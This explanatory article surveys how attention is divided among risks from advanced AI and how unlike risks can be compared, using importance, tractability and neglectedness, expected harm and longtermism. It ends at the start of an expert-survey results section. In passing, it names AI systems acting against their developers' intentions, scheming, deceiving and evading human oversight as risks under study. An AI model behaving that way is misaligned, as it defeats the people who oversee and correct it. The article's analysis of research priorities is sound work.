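# Neglected risks from advanced AI and how attention is divided among them

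## What does it mean to call an AI risk neglected?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) here means the most capable general-purpose systems, which can write programs, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. People fear many harms from these systems. Attackers may use them to break into hospital computers or design a pathogen. The systems may act against the intentions of the companies that run them. Workers may lose their livelihoods, a few firms or officials may gain power that nobody else can check, and people may lose skills that they hand over to machines. Governments, companies, charities and researchers divide their effort unevenly among these risks, and critics say that some get far too little.

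Tests of AI models reflect this uneven attention. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a single test set on AI agents and biosecurity, contains 107 evaluations. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) assesses one new model's large-scale dangers in four categories: biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and cyber offence. It names six tests under biological weapons alone, but has no category for power concentration, in which a small group uses AI to gain extreme and lasting control. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) measured how readily 24 models help users who want to gain power or take it from others. They knew of no earlier evaluation of that kind.

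This contrast is less damning than it looks. A test can score whether a model gives correct advice on a laboratory procedure, but it can't score the balance of power in a country, which isn't a property of a model. Martorell and colleagues found that models refused 23.6% of requests to take power from another party, and 41.3% when that party was a whole society. These figures measure how models respond to such requests, not how likely a power grab is. Courts, competition authorities and election officials also work against concentrated power without testing models. Whether the risk is neglected depends on what work one counts and how much attention the risk deserves.

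### Catastrophic, existential and societal risk

A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on a very large scale, though studies and laws set the threshold differently. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to judge AI risks over five years. They defined catastrophic harm as, for example, more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. A wave of cyberattacks could therefore qualify through financial loss alone, without killing anyone. These thresholds are hard to regard as equal, because equating a million deaths with $100 billion values each life at $100,000. The researchers also note that authoritarian lock-in, a dictatorship that nobody can remove, may belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to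 one million.

The choice of harms matters as much as the numbers. The survey's public summary, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists ten areas of harm, including physical injury, financial loss, and damage to democratic norms and privacy, but none covers harm to AI systems. The experts struggled to rate the danger of mistreating AI systems that might be able to suffer, and Saeri and colleagues left it out of their severity chart.

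An existential risk is a chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, an essay from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, counts permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity alongside extinction. A disaster that killed a million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity could recover.

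Societal risk is the chance of harm to institutions, livelihoods, shared knowledge or ways of life. Such harm often builds gradually, without a single disaster. A steady fall in openings for young writers would be an example.

One risk can fall under all three terms, as power concentration does, because they concern different things: the size of a harm, its permanence and what it damages. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, break the extreme case into three components: AI enables a small group to acquire power, the group uses that power to disempower most people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it.

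Suppose one firm's AI did most of the work in a country's offices, ministries and security services. Employees would lose their bargaining power and officials would come to depend on the firm, which is societal harm even if its owners mean well. If the owners then stripped most citizens of any say, the result could meet the survey's threshold for catastrophe even if no one died. It could become existential if the owners entrenched their power. Past rulers needed generals, officials and workers who could desert them, and the rulers themselves eventually died. Stead and Hobbs argue that loyal AI systems could replace those people, and that values built into the systems could outlast the ruler. If such an order spread across the world, humanity might never escape it.

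### How researchers sort AI risks

The most extensive catalogue comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, set out to collect every general classification of AI risks that they could find. Their database now holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They sort these by the kind of harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains:

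| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; attacks on AI systems |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; loss of a shared reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud and targeted manipulation |
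| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralisation; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics between developers or states; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

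A second scheme in the same work sorts risks by whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intended, and whether it arises before or after deployment. Of the risks in the published lists, 62% arise after deployment and 13% before it.

The average framework covers only eight of the 24 subdomains. More than three quarters include something on AI system safety, but only 7% mention dangers from many AI systems interacting, and 3% mention AI welfare. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk is, so these percentages show how often frameworks mention a risk but not whether omitting it was a mistake.

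The risk categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits both "cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm" and "dangerous capabilities", as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. Counting all biosecurity work under the first category makes the second look more neglected than it is.

Governments more often meet a shorter scheme. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international bodies. They use three groups:

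- Malicious use, where someone means to do harm, covers AI-generated content and crime, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control.
- Systemic risks result from the wide use of capable AI across society, and the report treats two of them: effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

The word "systemic" is confusing because the European Union's AI Act uses it for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. A biological weapon made with AI is a systemic risk under the Act but is classified as malicious use in the report.

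Bengio and colleagues also narrowed their scope after the 2025 edition, which covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. They now focus on risks that emerge at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement a United Nations panel with a broader remit. An Indian minister's foreword mentions concentration of power among the challenges under review, but none of the eight sections on risks is devoted to it. A reader who relied on the table of contents for a list of dangers would miss it, along with the topics deliberately left to others.

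### Kinds of attention

Attention here means effort that someone can count: money, people, research papers, tests, rules (both laws and companies' own policies) and news coverage. Researchers have also begun to count public conversation, though it is a looser measure.

These measures can rank the same risk quite differently. Leading developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which name the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) point out that these frameworks converge on three dangers: cyberattack, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Judged by company policy, these risks get the most attention. Silva and Oduro also used a language model to classify papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of 2,182 papers on AI safety, only 28 were mainly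 about biological risk, tests for dangerous capabilities, scheming and deception by AI systems, or methods of controlling such systems.

That second count probably understates the effort against catastrophe. The classifier gave each paper one main subject, so it put the 422 papers on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) under another heading, though some of that work bears on weapons. Biosecurity researchers also have reasons not to publish their results openly. *BioSecBench-Refusal*, for example, restricts access to its full test set.

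How neglected a risk appears depends on which tests are counted. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies that European guidance asks developers to assess. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. But most of the six benchmarks are general tests of knowledge, reasoning or bias, and companies run their weapons tests separately, so public benchmarks alone would make weapons risks look neglected. Anthropic, for instance, tested its Mythos 5.1 model before release and judged that it could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon.

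Rules can be counted in the same way. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) tallies federal documents against the MIT subdomains. For public conversation, *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) builds a list of AI harms from Reddit comments. The list includes addiction to AI and large amounts of unlabelled AI content, but omits power centralisation, environmental harm and AI welfare.

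Addiction is a risk that people talk about but AI researchers seldom study. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) discuss it alongside deskilling, the loss of abilities such as critical thinking when people rely on AI. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences for relevant keywords. Among some 18,000 papers from 2025, they found ten on threats to cognition and mental health. Only two papers in their search dealt with addiction, and none with deskilling. They cite media coverage of both problems but don't measure it. The Reddit list provides some independent evidence of public concern about addiction.

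Part of the explanation is that journalists and AI researchers need different material. A journalist can write about one teenager who depends on a chatbot, but an AI researcher usually needs something to score. A slur or a recipe for a poison is visible in a single answer, while dependence develops over many conversations. Chalkidis and Søgaard add that companies work first on harms that the law already covers, and that university researchers tend to follow the companies' agenda. These reasons are largely their own impression of the field.

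"Almost absent from research" can also mean absent from only one field. A keyword search of AI conferences will miss psychologists and educationalists who publish elsewhere, and Bengio and colleagues did cite early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) similarly finds that AI's present effects on working conditions and the environment are much more prominent in AI ethics papers than in AI safety papers. Counting only the safety papers would make those effects seem neglected.

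### Three claims that sound alike

People who call a risk neglected may mean that it gets little effort, that it gets less effort than some other risk, or that it gets less than it warrants. Only the last amounts to neglect, because a risk can get little effort, or less than another risk, and still get as much as it warrants.

To show that a risk receives little effort, one has to count the people working on it and decide whose work qualifies. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* estimates that a few dozen people, in a handful of organisations, work on the AI-driven form of that risk. It also says that many people in governments, the legal system, universities and civil society work on power concentration in general. It is unclear whether to count people such as a competition lawyer who investigates a cloud-computing company, and including them could make the total much larger.

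Claiming that one risk gets less attention than another requires counting the attention to both in the same way. 80,000 Hours estimates that a few thousand people work on the most important risks from advanced AI, and compares this with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of Nature Conservancy, a single environmental organisation, and the more than 8,000 of the World Health Organization. A 2025 analysis that it cites found only 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI, but included only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. The comparison holds with either figure, but it is between people working on one narrow problem and the entire staff of organisations that work on many.

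The claim that an AI risk is neglected needs evidence on how severe the risk is and what more effort would achieve. Suppose that 1,000 people work on one risk and 50 on another. This division may be sensible if the second risk is much smaller, or if nobody can think of anything useful for more people to do about it. The first risk may even be the neglected one, if another hundred people working on it would prevent a great deal of harm.

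In the study of how to prioritize the world's problems, neglectedness means how little effort a problem already receives. Tractability is how much of the problem a given proportional increase in effort would solve, and marginal value is the good done by the next unit of money or work, rather than by the average unit. Neglect suggests high marginal value, because the first people to enter a field can take the easiest and most useful tasks. 80,000 Hours uses this reasoning when it says that each additional person can make a bigger difference in a neglected field. The inference fails where the early tasks are very hard, or where other institutions have already done them.

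People can disagree about how severe a risk is even when no data is missing. Silva and Oduro argue that AI safety researchers treat harm to Black people as "bias" and reserve "catastrophe" for other harms, and that severity does not explain the distinction. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none names Black communities. They acknowledge that this is partly because their definitions put most work on social bias in the ethics category. So they also checked the wording of the 254 papers that focus on race, whatever their category, and found three that describe racial harm in the language of safety. These counts show how researchers label racial harm, but not whether it warrants more of the effort now going to weapons or loss of control. That depends on how one weighs continuing injuries to some people against a chance of disaster for everyone.

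For power concentration, the evidence on severity is stronger than the evidence on what more work would achieve. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed placed it among the five most severe AI risks. They also thought that the chance of catastrophe from it would stay above 10% over five years even if governments and companies took pragmatic measures. That could mean that the measures now available are too weak and the problem needs far more work, or that no kind of work would help much. 80,000 Hours concedes that so few people have tried to address the problem that it is hard to tell how tractable it is.

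## How can unlike risks be compared?

The claim that power concentration gets too little effort compares it with other risks the same people could work on. These risks have no common unit of harm. A cyberattack costs money, a pathogen kills people, and an entrenched ruler takes away people's say in how they live. Risk managers in companies and governments usually compare harms by likelihood and severity. Donors and researchers who want to do as much good as possible also ask what a little more effort would change.

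### Likelihood times severity

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes general guidance on managing risk. Its *Risk management* (2018) defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" and notes that people usually express it through its sources, the events that might occur, their consequences and their likelihood, but it doesn't call for multiplying these together. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI Risk Management Framework from the United States' National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), comes closer to that by treating risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. NIST is now updating the framework, and ISO has marked its standard for revision.

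The simplest way to combine a risk's probability and severity is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm. A 20% chance of 5,000 deaths and a 0.01% chance of ten million deaths both come to 1,000 expected deaths. Using this measure keeps people from ignoring a disaster merely because it is unlikely, or from fearing it without regard to the odds. But few people would treat these two risks as interchangeable, and they have good reasons not to.

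Some harms are easier to reverse than others. Hospitals recover from a computer failure, while a dictatorship that controls every means of removing it may never end. An analyst can include permanence in the severity figure by adding up the harm over all the years it lasts, but must then decide how many years to count. Risks also differ in timing. A danger ten years away leaves time to learn more, unless the remedy takes ten years to build. NIST warns that some risks are latent and grow as AI systems change, so early measurements can differ from later ones.

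The product also ignores who is harmed. A $1 billion loss counts the same whether it falls on bank shareholders or low-paid workers, though the workers would suffer more. NIST points out that harms can affect groups differently and that the people harmed are not always a system's users. For example, an automated screening program can reject a job applicant who has never used it.

The hardest problem is deep uncertainty, where nobody has a sound basis for choosing a probability. Suppose half of a panel puts the chance of a disaster killing ten million people at 0.01%, and the other half puts it at 1%. These estimates imply 1,000 and 100,000 expected deaths. The average is 50,500, and nearly all of it comes from the higher estimate, however weak the evidence for it. NIST notes that being unable to measure a risk does not show that the risk is high or low. The lack of an estimate is therefore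 a poor reason either to ignore a risk or to put it first.

Multiplying probability by severity works best for events that either happen or don't, such as an attack or an accident. Many societal risks develop gradually. If AI slowly takes over the work that young lawyers learn from, the harm has no single date, and asking for its probability makes little sense until someone specifies how much of the work, in which country and by when. ISO allows for consequences that grow through cascading and cumulative effects, but an assessor still has to describe how they would grow.

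Some guidance departs from multiplying likelihood by impact when the stakes are very high. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) adapts an older NIST scale for rating impacts and adds factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences for society. NIST's framework recommends that development and deployment stop safely where catastrophic risks are present, until the people responsible can manage them. A large expected benefit does not offset this limit on acceptable risk. The framework lets each organisation decide how much risk it will tolerate.

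Putting different harms on one scale also requires exchange rates. A scoring table by 80,000 Hours treats raising world output by $1 trillion a year as equal to saving ten million years of healthy life annually, or $100,000 per healthy year. The thresholds in Saeri and colleagues' survey imply $100,000 for an entire life. Neither rate comes from a measurement, and the survey's gives financial disasters far more weight relative to deadly ones than the table's does.

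### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Deciding where the next researcher should work takes more than a measure of expected harm, even a perfect one. A large asteroid that nobody could deflect would be a terrible risk, but working on it would be a poor use of a career. The usual tool for this decision is the ITN framework, which comes from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to find out how to do the most good with their money and time. According to *ITN framework*, an entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 while choosing causes for a charitable funder. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, gave it a mathematical form in late 2014, which 80,000 Hours adopted.

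The formula multiplies three ratios. The right-hand column uses invented numbers for a risk with 50 people working on it and 10,000 expected deaths.

| Factor | Ratio | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | Good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved | 100 deaths averted for each 1% solved |
| Tractability | Percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in effort | 0.1% solved for each 1% more effort |
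| Neglectedness | Percentage increase in effort ÷ extra person | 2% more effort for each extra person |

Multiplying the three ratios cancels "percentage of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in effort", because each is the denominator of one ratio and the numerator of the next. The result is the good done per extra person, which in the example is 100 × 0.1 × 2, or 20 deaths averted. With 500 people already at work, one more would increase the effort by only 0.2% and avert two deaths, if the other two ratios stayed the same.

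80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* scores each factor on a scale where two extra points represent a tenfold difference. A field with about 100 full-time staff gets 8 for neglectedness, and a field with 10,000 gets 4. Adding scores is therefore equivalent to multiplying ratios. The organisation is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the totals differ by at least four points, a factor of 100. It also doubts that the 10,000-fold differences its scores sometimes produce are real.

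The result depends heavily on how broadly each problem is defined. A well-chosen narrow problem tends to rank above a broad one, as malaria ranks above "global health". "Pathogens designed with AI" may likewise look more pressing than "misuse of AI" simply because it leaves out the less promising parts. The worst mistake is to use one definition for importance and another for neglectedness. Someone could judge the importance of power concentration by everything a captured state might do to its citizens, but judge its neglectedness by the few dozen people who study the AI-driven form, leaving out the courts and election officials who also guard against it.

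80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, meaning people who consciously work on the problem, and accounts for everyone else's contribution when it estimates tractability. For example, few researchers work on preventing the causes of ageing, but a much larger number in the rest of biomedicine produce most of the useful findings. Doubling the small group would therefore solve less of the problem than its size suggests. The method is sound if analysts make this adjustment, but they will exaggerate the value of new work if they count a few dozen specialists and then estimate tractability as though nobody else were helping.

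### Why a crowded field offers less

The case for neglectedness rests on diminishing returns, because the first people in a field take the easiest tasks. A common way to express this is to suppose that the benefit from spending *x* on a risk is

benefit = *w* × ln *x*,

where ln is the natural logarithm and *w* is a weight for how much good a given proportional increase in spending does. The weight combines importance with tractability, so a dreadful risk that nobody can reduce has a low *w*. On this curve every doubling adds the same benefit, about 0.69*w*, whether spending rises from 1 to 2 or from 100 to 200.

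The marginal value of spending is the slope of the curve at any point, *w*/*x*. The formula gives the same answer. Spending 1% more adds *w*/100, which is importance times tractability. One more unit of spending is an increase of 100/*x* per cent, so it adds *w*/100 × 100/*x* = *w*/*x*.

Suppose a donor has a fixed sum to divide among the risks. If the next unit of money would do more good on one risk than on another, the donor gains by moving money to the first. These gains end only when *w*/*x*, the good done by the next unit, is the same for every risk. Each *x* is then proportional to its *w*, so the best split gives each risk a share of the money equal to its share of the total weight.

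The following numbers are invented. Risk A has the greater weight, but it also receives twelve times as much money.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight (*w*) | 6 | 4 |
| Present spending (*x*) | 60 | 5 |
| Value of the next unit (*w*/*x*) | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Best split of the same 65 units | 39 | 26 |
| Value of the next unit after the change | 0.15 | 0.15 |

At present, another unit of funding would do eight times as much good on B as on A. Moving 21 units from A to B would lose about 2.6 units of benefit on A and gain about 6.6 on B. A should still get 60% of the total, so equal funding would give B too much. A is the greater danger, but that doesn't justify the present split.

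How far this can be trusted depends on whether returns actually follow a logarithm. In a post on setting research priorities, Cotton-Barratt argues that they roughly do so in areas made up of many different problems. He cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who found that the number of first-rate scientific discoveries grew at a steady rate while the resources behind them grew exponentially, as a logarithm predicts. Similarly, the number of new drugs approved each year in the United States had stayed roughly level while spending grew exponentially, so the total number approved rose roughly in a straight line. Cotton-Barratt notes that the drug trend may not be due only to the easiest discoveries running out.

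He expects returns to be higher than the logarithm predicts at the start of a field's life and lower near the end. One study he cites compared the number of leading contributors with the total number of contributors and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square root in new ones. This matters because many of the AI risks that people call neglected belong to very new fields. If benefit were *w* times the square root of *x* in the example, with the same weights, the next unit would do only 2.3 times as much good on B as on A, and the best split would be 45 for A and 20 for B. B should still get more than it does now, but the case for moving money would be much weaker.

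The weights are harder to estimate than the spending. In a field with a long record, one can estimate them from past progress. Cotton-Barratt supposes, as an illustration, that medical research grows by 3% a year and adds six months of healthy life expectancy per decade. Each 3% increase then adds about 0.6 months, and a doubling would add about 14 months. Loss of control and AI-assisted coups have no series of past disasters against which to measure progress, so their weights come from judgement.

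### Double counting and thresholds

Critics have objected that the formula counts diminishing returns twice. In casual use, people often call a problem tractable when newcomers can make progress easily, which is partly because few others have tried, and then count neglectedness as a separate advantage. In the invented example, this would multiply the eightfold difference in the value of the next unit by the twelvefold difference in spending, making B appear 96 times better than A.

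The formal version avoids this error by defining tractability in terms of a proportional increase in effort. Doubling a field takes five more researchers if it has five, and 500 more if it has 500. If returns are logarithmic, the size of the field then has no further effect on tractability. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework*, a draft posted in October 2025, similarly suggests that many published criticisms apply mainly to the informal version.

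But *Against neglectedness*, an essay critical of 80,000 Hours' method, points out that the middle terms in the formal version cancel whatever their values, leaving only "good done per extra person", which is what one wanted to know in the first place. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, likewise observed that exact definitions turn a rule of thumb into an identity. The three factors are useful only if someone can estimate them separately with less guesswork than estimating the answer directly. 80,000 Hours accepts that studies of what past projects achieved per dollar, where they exist, are a sensible alternative. It uses the formula because such studies are scarce for political campaigns and original research, which make up much of the work on AI risk.

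The formula also fails when nobody is working on a problem. The first person to start is then an infinite percentage increase, and a logarithmic curve gives that person's first hour infinite value, which is an artefact of the mathematics. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that any problem already receives at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

Thresholds are a more serious difficulty, because some work achieves nothing until there is enough of it. In *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, Côté and Steuwer (2022) describe a farmer who needs to move a boulder that takes two people to lift. Because the first worker can't move it alone, the second appears to produce the whole result. A farmer who judged the value of a second worker by what the first achieved would stop at one. Côté and Steuwer argue that political and cultural change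 often works like this. Footbinding in China lasted a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority gave it up, because families no longer had to bind their daughters' feet for them to marry.

Côté and Steuwer note that the Shapley value, a concept from game theory, could in principle divide the credit. It averages each person's contribution over every order in which the group could have formed, so it gives each of the two workers half a boulder. But using it on a reform campaign would require knowing what every possible combination of participants would have achieved, and nobody knows that. They conclude that charity evaluators should admit that their rankings are less precise than they look. Broi makes a related criticism in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, questioning the assumption that work on large institutions has diminishing returns.

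A new field also has to get past some practical obstacles. *A cause can be too neglected* points out that there is no earlier research to build on, every employee is a beginner, and potential supporters have never heard of the problem. Large fields, meanwhile, can still offer high returns. Donny Feng argues that returns often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off. His example is solar power, which dominated the record $386 billion invested in renewable energy in the first half of 2025 but still supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity.

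The best reply is to judge a large enough block of effort instead of the next dollar. If risk B in the example had a threshold at 20 units, raising its spending from 5 to 6 would achieve nothing. Moving 15 units from A to B would reach the threshold but reduce the benefit from A by about 1.7 units, so the move is worthwhile if reaching the threshold produces more benefit than that. A donor with one unit to give should find out whether others will supply the other 14.

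Thresholds also weaken the rule less when nobody knows where they are. Cotton-Barratt had argued earlier that for a single problem of unknown difficulty, expected benefits often grow logarithmically with effort. Suppose a solution is as likely to need between 10 and 100 units of work as between 100 and 1,000, or between 1,000 and 10,000. Each tenfold increase in effort then adds the same chance of success. This may be true of a technical problem such as making AI systems reliably honest, but it isn't true of a treaty that takes effect only when a named group of countries has ratified it, because the number of ratifications still needed is known.

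### Empty fields and shared remedies

A problem may be neglected because no one has found an approach that works. 80,000 Hours concedes that neglectedness is a good sign only when people are ignoring a problem for bad reasons. Its example is ageing, which few research institutes address at its source, partly because many scientists think the problem is extremely hard.

Suppose, in the model above, that every funder knew the true weights, shared the same values and divided money accordingly. Spending would then be proportional to weight, and an extra unit of spending would do equal good everywhere. A small field would be small because its weight was low, and moving money into it would gain nothing. Low spending is therefore evidence of opportunity only to the extent that other funders are mistaken, badly informed or pursuing something else. If they know things about a risk that an outsider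 doesn't, their decision not to fund it should lower the outsider's estimate of its weight, *w*.

There is often reason to think that funders have goals other than reducing risk. Companies can't charge the public for a general reduction in danger, and officials have little reason to spend on a benefit that arrives after they leave office. Researchers who work on a problem between two disciplines may not get promoted in either. 80,000 Hours adds that someone who cares about an outcome far more than most people do should expect to find good opportunities that others have passed over. Early work in an empty field is also useful because funding a few people to try may be the only way to learn whether a problem can be solved. That argument supports a small grant but not hundreds of staff.

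*Everything is neglected* raises a different doubt about the word "neglected". Nearly every good cause receives less than it "should", so calling one neglected is trivially true unless it is compared with others that the same donors might realistically support. This is a fair criticism of much campaigning, and the model shows how to answer it. When the total is fixed at 65 units, B can fall below its best share only if A is above its own. Anyone who calls an AI risk neglected should therefore be able to say which work should shrink, or that the total should grow and where the money would come from.

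Much real work addresses more than one risk, which the calculation so far has ignored. For instance, better protection for the files that contain a trained model could keep the model from both criminals and spies, and public reporting of AI incidents could help many kinds of investigators. 80,000 Hours recommends including such spillovers in a problem's importance, but they also affect which work is best to do.

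In the example, a unit that helped with both risks as fully as a specialised unit would be worth 0.1 plus 0.8, or 0.9. But general measures usually help less with each risk than specialised ones do. At the current split of spending, a shared remedy beats specialised work on B only if it is at least 89% as effective on each risk. At the best split, where the next unit is worth the same on both risks, it needs to be only slightly more than 50% as effective. Shared remedies are therefore more attractive when attention is already well balanced than when one risk is badly neglected.

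Spillovers can be harmful too. Giving one agency control over all the most powerful models might make it harder for terrorists to use them but easier for the people in charge of that agency to seize power. Efforts can also cancel out. *Against neglectedness* cites climate activists who campaign for nuclear power and others who campaign against it. If the two sides exactly offset each other, they achieve nothing for the climate, yet the field would look less neglected than before when measured by money and staff.

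### How much future people count

The largest disagreements about weights concern people who do not yet exist. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everybody. For people alive today, the second war is only about 1% worse. If future generations count, it is vastly worse, because none of them will live. Longtermism is the view that helping future generations should be a key moral priority.

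Its supporters start from the intuition that leaving broken glass in a forest is no less wrong if a child steps on it in 100 years than if a child steps on it next week. They then consider how many people could live in the future. 80,000 Hours makes the simplifying assumption of one generation per century for 100 million years, which gives a million future generations.

An invented comparison shows how much counting future generations can change the ranking of two risks. One risk has a 10% chance of killing ten million people, after which the world recovers. The other has a 0.01% chance of killing all eight billion people. Counting only people now alive, the first carries one million expected deaths and the second 800,000, so the first is slightly worse. Adding 100 future generations of the same size makes the second about 80 times worse. Adding a million generations makes it about 800,000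 times worse. Almost no difference in tractability or neglectedness would then be large enough to put the first risk back on top.

Some philosophers argue that we can care about future people without having to regret it if they never exist. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, and extinction deprives no future people of anything because they never exist. The example of the child in the forest is compatible with both positions, since that child does exist and is hurt. A person-affecting view would lower the weight of extinction much more than that of a lasting dictatorship, because the dictatorship's future subjects would exist and live badly. Critics usually reply that the view has trouble explaining why it would be wrong to let humanity end painlessly if everyone alive agreed to it.

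Another response is to discount future harms, as economists discount future income. At 1% a year, an injury a century from now counts a little over a third as much as the same injury today, and all million future generations together count about 0.6 times as much as the present one. The two invented risks would then be nearly equal. Longtermists accept discounting a benefit because it might not arrive, but they object to counting the child's pain for less merely because it happens later.

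Uncertainty about humanity's survival can by itself greatly reduce estimates of how many future lives are at stake. If other dangers carry a 1% chance of ending humanity in every future century, then preventing extinction now secures about 100 further centuries on average, even if the Earth stays habitable for much longer. At 10% per century, it secures fewer than ten. The largest estimates therefore depend on humanity becoming much safer than it is today and staying that way. Longtermists who hold that the present century is unusually dangerous make this assumption, and a critic can dispute it while accepting all of their moral premises.

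The disagreement over whether to count future people matters less for risks that are already large for people alive today. If an AI system had a 1% chance of killing everyone, that would be 80 million expected deaths, enough to outrank most other dangers even without counting future generations. The disagreement matters most when a permanent harm is very unlikely, or when it kills few people now, as with a peaceful takeover that never ends. Anyone ranking such risks should show the result with and without future people. If the order changes, the disagreement is moral, and more data about AI won't resolve it.

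### Four questions for a claim of neglect

Readers told that some AI risk is neglected will seldom have enough figures to apply the formula. Four questions cover its inputs, and the invented example shows roughly how wrong each answer would have to be to change the conclusion.

1. How severe is the risk? The answer should state a probability, a period and a kind of harm, and say whether recovery is possible. In the example, B's weight would have to be eight times too high before the next unit did as much good on A. That sounds like a wide margin, but for a disaster whose chance might be 0.01% or 1% it is an easy mistake to make.

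2. Who already works on it? The count should include people who reduce the risk under another name, and effort that is likely to arrive soon. If 35 units of uncounted work were already helping with B, its true spending would be 40 and its whole advantage would be gone. 80,000 Hours puts the number of people working on AI alignment and control at about 1,000 and on many other AI risks in the tens, and figures that small are especially sensitive to whom one leaves out.

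3. What would more work achieve? A good answer names a project, such as a test, a law or an experiment, and explains how it would lower the probability or the damage. It also says how much is needed before anything happens. "More research" is a weak answer unless the research could change what somebody does.

4. Is there a good reason for the gap? The most useful evidence is an account of why companies, governments and other donors have stayed away. They may gain nothing from reducing the risk, or may never have noticed it. They may also have tried and failed, or concluded that it is best to wait until the technology is clearer. 80,000 Hours suggests asking who else would step in if one did nothing. If a security firm or a ministry would do the same work a year later, the new effort has bought one year of protection, and its value depends on how dangerous that year is.

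## Which AI risks do experts consider most severe?

Most of the disasters people fear from AI have never happened, so estimates of their severity come largely from asking specialists. Earlier surveys tended to ask about the danger from AI as a whole, which is little help in deciding whether to prioritize cyberattacks or unemployment. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to judge 24 separate risks, the subdomains of the MIT taxonomy, over the five years to late 2030.

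### How the survey worked

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They ran rounds in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. In the later rounds, participants saw charts of the group's answers, other experts' comments, and AI-generated summaries of those comments. Anonymity keeps experts from swaying the group by reputation, and the comments can help participants who misread a definition, but neither guarantees accurate answers.

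To qualify, experts needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. Nearly half worked at universities, and nine worked at leading AI companies. About four in five came from Europe or North America. The team invited 826 people, either directly or after a colleague nominated them, and 20% took part. Others volunteered through a public form. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts.

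For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was. The researchers described the levels for ten kinds of harm, including these two:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
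| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |

An expert who put 15 points on the top level was giving the risk a 15% chance of catastrophe. A loss of $50 billion fits no level on the scale. The researchers created this gap during testing, when they raised the threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion after noticing that some risks already cause more damage than that every year.

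Experts rated each risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations continue what they are doing but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", governments and organisations make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers kept the second description short because a stated budget might have anchored answers, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined quite different policies.

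### What the experts estimated

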